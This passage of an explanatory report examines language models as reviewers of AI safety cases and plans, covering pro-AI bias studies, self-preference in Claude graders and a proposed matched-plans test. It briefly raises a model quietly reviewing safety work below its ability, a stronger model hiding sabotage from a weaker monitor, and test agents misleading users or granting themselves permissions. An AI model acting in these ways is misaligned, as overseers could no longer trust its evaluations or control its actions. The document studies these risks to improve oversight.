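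The table also shows an advantage of in-house models, since the least independent reviewers had the most access. No outsider read the Slack discussions, but a model can read them without carrying trade secrets to a competitor. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, argues that this makes such reviews valuable to outsiders. People may not trust a company's judgement on a messy question that it wants to answer in its own favour, but they can more easily believe that it didn't lie about what a model wrote.

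This defence covers only one kind of dishonesty. Anthropic could report the model's answer truthfully even if training had made that answer too kind. Mythos 5 began its review by disclosing that it was a Claude model assessing other Claude models. A human reviewer should make the same disclosure, but readers can't judge the size or direction of the bias from it.

Shared blind spots are a problem even if nobody is biased. In the assessment of Opus 4.8, tools based on Opus 4.7 summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts and rated how worrying they were. Researchers read some of the results, and Mythos Preview reviewed the resulting report. Both stages could miss a kind of misbehaviour that Claude models tend to overlook. A rival company's model would be more independent, though models from different companies also share many errors. Few developers would let a competitor's model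 read their internal messages.

A model might also have its own leanings about AI safety work. If so, it could review a safety case less well than it can, without disclosing this.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, proposed testing the reviews by making the summary unreasonable to various degrees and seeing whether the model's verdict changes. A review that called every version fair would be worthless, however much the model had read. Anthropic could run this test by deleting a true disclosure from the draft, such as the speculation about graders, and repeating the review. Doing this with many deletions would measure recall, the share of omissions the review catches. Some drafts should remain unchanged as controls.

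No published study seems to have blindly compared language models with expert reviewers on an AI developer's safety case. The DeepMind case is an obvious candidate, but the training data of models trained since April 2026 may include the human review. A fair comparison would use an unpublished case and give the models and the reviewers the same documents. Someone would rewrite all the objections in one style, and independent experts would then judge each one without knowing its source. The organisers should also record time and cost, because a model that finds half as much as the reviewers in 24 minutes could still be worth using before a three-month review begins.

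## Whether models favour readings that assume capable AI

Companies that sell AI train language models on text that includes a lot of enthusiasm about AI, so the models may be less critical of plans that depend on AI. Suppose the government adds a sentence to the licensing plan: "AI software will run the tests, so the regulator will need only 20 staff." The plan now depends on software that can find dangerous abilities, including any that a developer has missed or hidden.

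A capability-optimistic reading takes for granted that AI will be able to do what the argument or plan requires. A model that reads the new sentence this way might object that 20 people can't handle the paperwork, but not ask whether the software works.

### Three kinds of optimism

Expecting fast AI progress is a belief about the world. If someone thinks AI will do most scientific research by 2028, later events will show whether they were right.

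A plan may need AI to do a specific job by a specific date, such as testing every licensed model by next spring. Accepting without question that it will is a habit of reading. Readers can have this habit whatever they expect of AI in general, so a sceptic skimming a budget may forget to check an assumption that someone expecting superintelligence within two years would question.

People and models can also overrate AI products and outputs. They might prefer an AI-written report to an equally good one by a person, or overestimate the pay in AI jobs. These biases are weak evidence of what they expect AI to be able to do next year.

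Most of the available experiments measure whether models overrate products and outputs, because that is the easiest tendency to check against a record. For a reviewer of plans, the tendency to favour readings that assume capable AI matters most.

### Which assumptions optimism hides

A reader who is optimistic about AI will miss an assumption for that reason only when the document depends on AI succeeding. An inability argument, like DeepMind's case about scheming, depends on AI failing, and a reader with a low opinion of AI will accept it too easily. The original licensing plan also assumes that some AI is weak, since its threshold works only if models trained with little compute remain unable to do serious harm.

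| Document | Unstated premise | Who is likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for AI software to test licensed models | The software finds dangerous abilities | An optimist about AI |
| Budget that relies on AI to halve a tax office's costs | AI can handle the difficult cases too | An optimist |
| Inability argument for a new model | Better tools won't give the model the missing ability | A pessimist about AI |
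| Licence threshold based on compute | Small models stay weak | A pessimist |
| Twenty-year plan to train more translators | AI won't replace most of them | A pessimist |

A document can also depend on both kinds of assumption, that AI is capable and that it is limited. Some developers use a weaker, trusted model to monitor a stronger, untrusted one. The argument for doing so assumes that the weaker model is good at noticing sabotage and that the stronger model is bad at hiding it. Someone optimistic about AI capabilities in general would question the second assumption but accept the first, and a pessimist would do the opposite.

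Telling a model to be sceptical about AI is therefore not a general remedy. The instruction would help with the tax office's budget, but it could make the model more willing to accept that a new system is too weak to be dangerous. An AI company that trained its models to be modest about what AI can do might unintentionally make them less critical of the company's own arguments of this kind.

### Advice, salaries and degree programmes

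*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested whether 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, rate AI more highly than comparable alternatives. The models ran without web access and, where possible, with reasoning off or at a minimum.

In the first experiment, the researchers asked the models for advice about what to invest in, what to study, which career to choose and what kind of company to start. They wrote 20 questions, each worded in five ways, and none mentioned AI. The models had to answer with a ranked list of five options. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, at an average position of 1.2. It was in nearly every list about studying or start-ups, 61% of those about careers and 41% of those about investment.

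Nobody knows how often AI ought to appear in such lists, so Trabelsi and colleagues call this result prominence rather than bias. The wording also favoured AI, because every question asked for the best or most promising options at present, and the researchers cite other work in which such phrases made models recommend AI more often. An official asking how to shorten the queues at a tax office would not use such phrases.

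The salary experiment had a record to compare with. It used 2,004 jobs from US Labor Department files, half of them in AI. Each AI job had a counterpart with the same year, occupation, state, industry and pay level. The models saw the job's title, occupation, location and a few other details, and estimated the annual salary. The error for each job was

error = 100 × (estimated salary − recorded salary) / recorded salary.

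If the files give $120,000 and the model estimates $132,000, the error is +10%. On average, the models overestimated AI salaries by 11.0% and other salaries by 3.5%, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. The difference ranged from 4.6 to 18.9 points across models.

Trabelsi and colleagues then took 495 pairs of jobs and swapped only the titles. Giving a job the AI title raised the models' pay estimate by 10.2%. In the files, the AI jobs in these pairs paid just 2.7% more than their counterparts, so the models overstated a real difference.

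However, the recorded salaries are "prevailing wages", the going rate for an occupation at a certain level in a certain area, and an employer may pay more. If companies pay AI specialists above the going rate, some of the apparent overestimates may be good guesses at actual pay. The title swap doesn't settle this, because there is no record of what a job would have paid under a different title.

The last experiment avoids the problem by using degree counts. Models estimated how many degrees and other qualifications a university programme awarded in a year, for 304 annual records of AI programmes and 304 of programmes in neighbouring subjects such as computer science and cybersecurity. They were given the type and size of the institution and the previous year's number, if there was one. The error was the logarithm of (1 + estimate)/(1 + actual number), with the ones added because the actual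 number was zero in 209 of the records.

The models' overestimate was 28% larger for AI programmes than for others. If they typically estimated 1.5 times the actual figure for other programmes, they would have estimated about 1.9 times the actual figure for AI. The gap was 39% when AI was compared with computer science alone, but that comparison used only 84 records. Among the 462 records with a number for the previous year, the gap was 15%, so it was probably much larger where the models had no history. This matters for planning because a plan to use AI in a new way has no history either.

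These results show that the label "AI" can raise a model's estimate when the other facts stay the same. If a similar effect occurred in a review, the model would scrutinise "AI software will search the images" less than "software will search the images". But pay and degrees measure how popular AI is, and a model could overestimate both while doubting that the regulator's software would work. The experiments also tested quick estimates with little or no reasoning, whereas a careful user would let a model think before reviewing a plan.

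### Attitudes to advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. A survey-based study by Bojic, Seychell and Cabarkapa, as summarised by Trabelsi and colleagues, found that language models express more positive attitudes to AGI than people do. But a positive attitude is different from a belief that AI is capable, and an experiment on AI risk shows that the two can differ widely.

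Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10%. In 88% of answers, the most likely cause was loss of control over AI. The prompt's description of that cause mentioned agents "far more intelligent than humans".

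This answer is pessimistic about where AI may lead, but it also assigns at least a 10% chance to AI powerful enough to defeat humanity. A model that gives it might object that people could lose control of AI under a plan to give AI more authority, while still assuming that the AI would be good at its job. A test that only counted the model's criticisms of AI would miss that assumption.

Kauk also found that the models agreed with each other far more than AI researchers did. The middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. In an earlier survey of 1,321 AI researchers, the middle 90% of answers to the same question ranged from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16%. Models released after early March 2026 gave more similar estimates than older ones, but their estimates were no higher on average.

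The agreement probably comes from shared training data. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk considers the estimates unlikely to be independent judgments. Asking several companies' models to review a plan may therefore not help much with premises about the future of AI. A panel of AI researchers would probably include someone who thinks such a premise is absurd, but a panel of models might not, and the user could mistake the models' agreement for a consensus among experts.

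The typical estimate rose with price, from 7% among the cheapest models to 13% among the most expensive, which are usually more capable. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates but raised the top of the range that models considered plausible. These results come from one question in English, so a different wording might produce a different consensus.

### AI-written text and self-preference

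The evidence on how models judge text is less consistent. Trabelsi and colleagues cite work by Laurito, Davis and colleagues in which language models tended to favour AI-generated content. They also cite Bo, Mok and Anderson, who found that models may prefer algorithms to human experts, although the paper's title calls these biases "inconsistent".

A preference for AI-written text could affect the review of any plan, even one unrelated to AI. If an official drafts a transport strategy with a language model and asks another model to find the strategy's hidden assumptions, the familiar style might make the reasoning seem more complete to the second model than it is. Researchers could test this by having a model rewrite a human-written plan without changing its content, and comparing the assumptions reviewers find in the two versions.

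Self-preference is narrower. It means that a model favours its own work or that of closely related models. Anthropic tested for it before releasing Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, because the company relies on Claude models to grade other Claude models. The test worked as follows:

1. A small Claude model produced records of an AI agent at work. In some of them, the agent did something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions.
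2. The model under test read each record and scored how safely the agent had behaved, on a ten-point scale.
3. The prompt stated that the agent was either Claude or another company's model. The record itself stayed the same, so any consistent difference in scores came from the label.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was clearly more lenient when it believed that the agent was Claude, especially when reminded that it was itself Claude. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, it was less than 0.1 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Anthropic gives no separate figure for the final version.

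The near-zero result didn't last. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 had also favoured transcripts with a Claude label, and that Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias. The bias averaged only 0.1 points, which hardly matters if it applies evenly to every record. But the average would also be 0.1 if the model scored 98% of records fairly and gave Claude five extra points on the other 2%, and those could be the records that matter most.

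These results don't conflict with the findings on salaries or AI-written text. Anthropic's test varied which AI company was named as the agent's maker, so it couldn't detect a bias towards AI as a whole. It also couldn't detect a preference for a familiar style, because the small Claude model had written all the records. And a grader can be strict about an agent's conduct while overestimating its abilities. In an inability argument, the concern would be a strict grader that underestimates those abilities.

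### The baseline problem

A model that expects more from AI than most people do isn't necessarily biased, because most people may expect too little. Recent forecasts suggest that they have often underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
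|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
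| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open maths problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |

The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they promised within six months arrived in six to 18 months.

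The last row shows how this could affect a reviewer of a hypothetical research strategy, written at the end of 2024, that depended on AI solving a famous open problem within two years. A model that shared the typical researcher's view would have called this premise hopeless. A reader more optimistic about AI capabilities might have let it pass, and would have been closer to the truth.

Forecasters did better in other comparisons. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 60%, and the result was about 73%. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Some people expected too much, including Lifland and Kokotajlo, whose "AI 2027" scenario predicted faster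 progress than has occurred so far.

An optimistic reading may be accurate about what AI can do and still be wrong about whether a plan will work. Todd and most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and plans often depend on effects of that kind. For a tax office to halve its costs, AI has to be able to answer taxpayers' questions, but the office also has to buy the system, connect it to old records, retrain staff and win over the unions.

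A model's training data may instead lead it to underestimate AI. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and gives its knowledge cutoff as June 2026. OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium Prize problem that September, so without web access the model would take the problem to be unsolved. Its training data also contain many years of text about what AI can't do, much of it out of date. Such a model could accept an inability argument without scrutiny because it believes that no AI has the relevant ability.

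None of the experiments above measures how much old training data leads a model to underestimate current AI. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same plans twice, once alone and once with a page of recent AI results. If the page changed how the model treated premises about AI but not premises about batteries or vaccines, outdated knowledge would be the likely cause.

Part of the baseline problem disappears if the reviewer separates listing an assumption from judging how likely it is. Whether a plan depends on AI software working is a fact about the plan, so the answer is the same for an optimist and a pessimist. If the plan would fail unless the software worked, an ideal reviewer who was 95% sure it would work would still list that assumption and put the 95% next to it. A model that omits the assumption has made a mistake even if the software turns out to work.

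Part of the problem remains, because no useful list includes every assumption. The more certain a premise is, the better the case for leaving it out, so reviewers rightly omit the assumption that the sun will rise. A fair test therefore has to compare premises that are about equally doubtful.

### A test with matched plans

None of these studies gave a model a strategic document and measured whether it was less critical of unstated premises about AI than of others. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's false-premise test of Mythos Preview. Anthropic asked models about made-up concepts, first directly ("Does X exist?") and then in a question that assumed the concept existed ("How is X typically applied?"). A model failed if it rejected the concept when asked directly but accepted it in the other question. Mythos Preview was the most consistent of the Claude models compared.

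The same method would work for a plan. A researcher could ask a model whether AI software can reliably find smuggled goods in X-ray images, and later ask it to write a staffing plan for a port that uses such software. If the first answer expresses serious doubts and the plan omits them, the model has accepted a premise it had reason to question. But this wouldn't show whether the model treats AI differently from other technologies, which would require comparing plans that differ only in the technology.

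A port might have to search 5,000 containers a day. One plan is to use AI software to read X-ray images and hire no additional inspectors. A matching plan replaces the software with a new kind of neutron scanner. Both depend on the unstated premise that the technology will find smuggled goods.

Another pair of plans works only if the technology fails. In one, the port will keep its present security seals for ten years because a smuggler could copy them only with an AI-controlled engraving machine. The other plan mentions a laser engraving machine instead. Both assume that the machine can't make a convincing copy.

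The flagging rate is the share of plans for which the model lists the unstated premise when asked for hidden assumptions. The lean is the difference between two flagging rates, with the signs arranged so that a positive number always means a capability-optimistic reading:

- If the plan needs the technology to succeed, lean = rate for the other technology − rate for AI.
- If the plan needs the technology to fail, lean = rate for AI − rate for the other technology.

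Suppose researchers write 200 plans of each of the four types, and a model produces these invented results:

| The plan needs the technology to | Flagging rate, AI | Flagging rate, other technology | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| succeed | 52% | 70% | 70 − 52 = 18 points |
| fail | 66% | 60% | 66 − 60 = 6 points |

The average lean is (18 + 6)/2 = 12 points. This model often misses the assumption that AI will work and is slightly more likely to identify the assumption that AI won't. If we treat the plans as independent, the 95% interval for the average is about 5 to 19 points, so the lean is unlikely to be due to chance. The interval for the 6-point figure alone includes zero.

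The test includes plans that need failure to rule out the possibility that a model is simply worse at finding any assumption in a plan about AI, perhaps because such plans are familiar to it or because it favours whatever AI companies write. A second model might have the same rates of 52% and 70% for plans that need success, but 42% for AI and 60% for the other technology when the plan needs failure. Its leans would be 18 and −18 points, which average zero, so it would show no particular tendency to assume that AI will succeed. A test that used only plans that need success would give both models the same score.

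For the results to be meaningful, experts should rate how doubtful each premise is without seeing the models' answers, and the researchers should keep only pairs with similar ratings. This is the hardest part, because the experts may underestimate AI, as most forecasters did. It would help to rate the plans shortly before the test and to include some premises that new results have already settled.

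Models may also attach stock warnings, such as that AI can make mistakes, to any plan that mentions AI. The test therefore needs control plans in which the premise doesn't matter, for example because the port keeps enough inspectors on call to search every container by hand. Suppose the model lists the premise in 30% of the AI controls and 10% of the controls for the other technology. Subtracting these rates from those for plans that depend on the premise leaves 52 − 30 = 22 points for AI and 70 − 10 = 60 for the other technology. The lean toward assuming capable AI grows from 18 points to 38, because many of the model's apparent successes with AI were stock warnings.

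Finally, the researchers should ask the model for the probability of each premise it lists, and then separately for those it omits. If a model omits the premise that the X-ray software works but, when asked, gives it only a 50% chance, the model failed to pick out a doubtful premise when reading the plan, which a checklist might fix. If it gives 95%, the omission reflects a high estimate of what AI can do, and the researchers can't call that estimate a bias until they know how well such software works in real ports.
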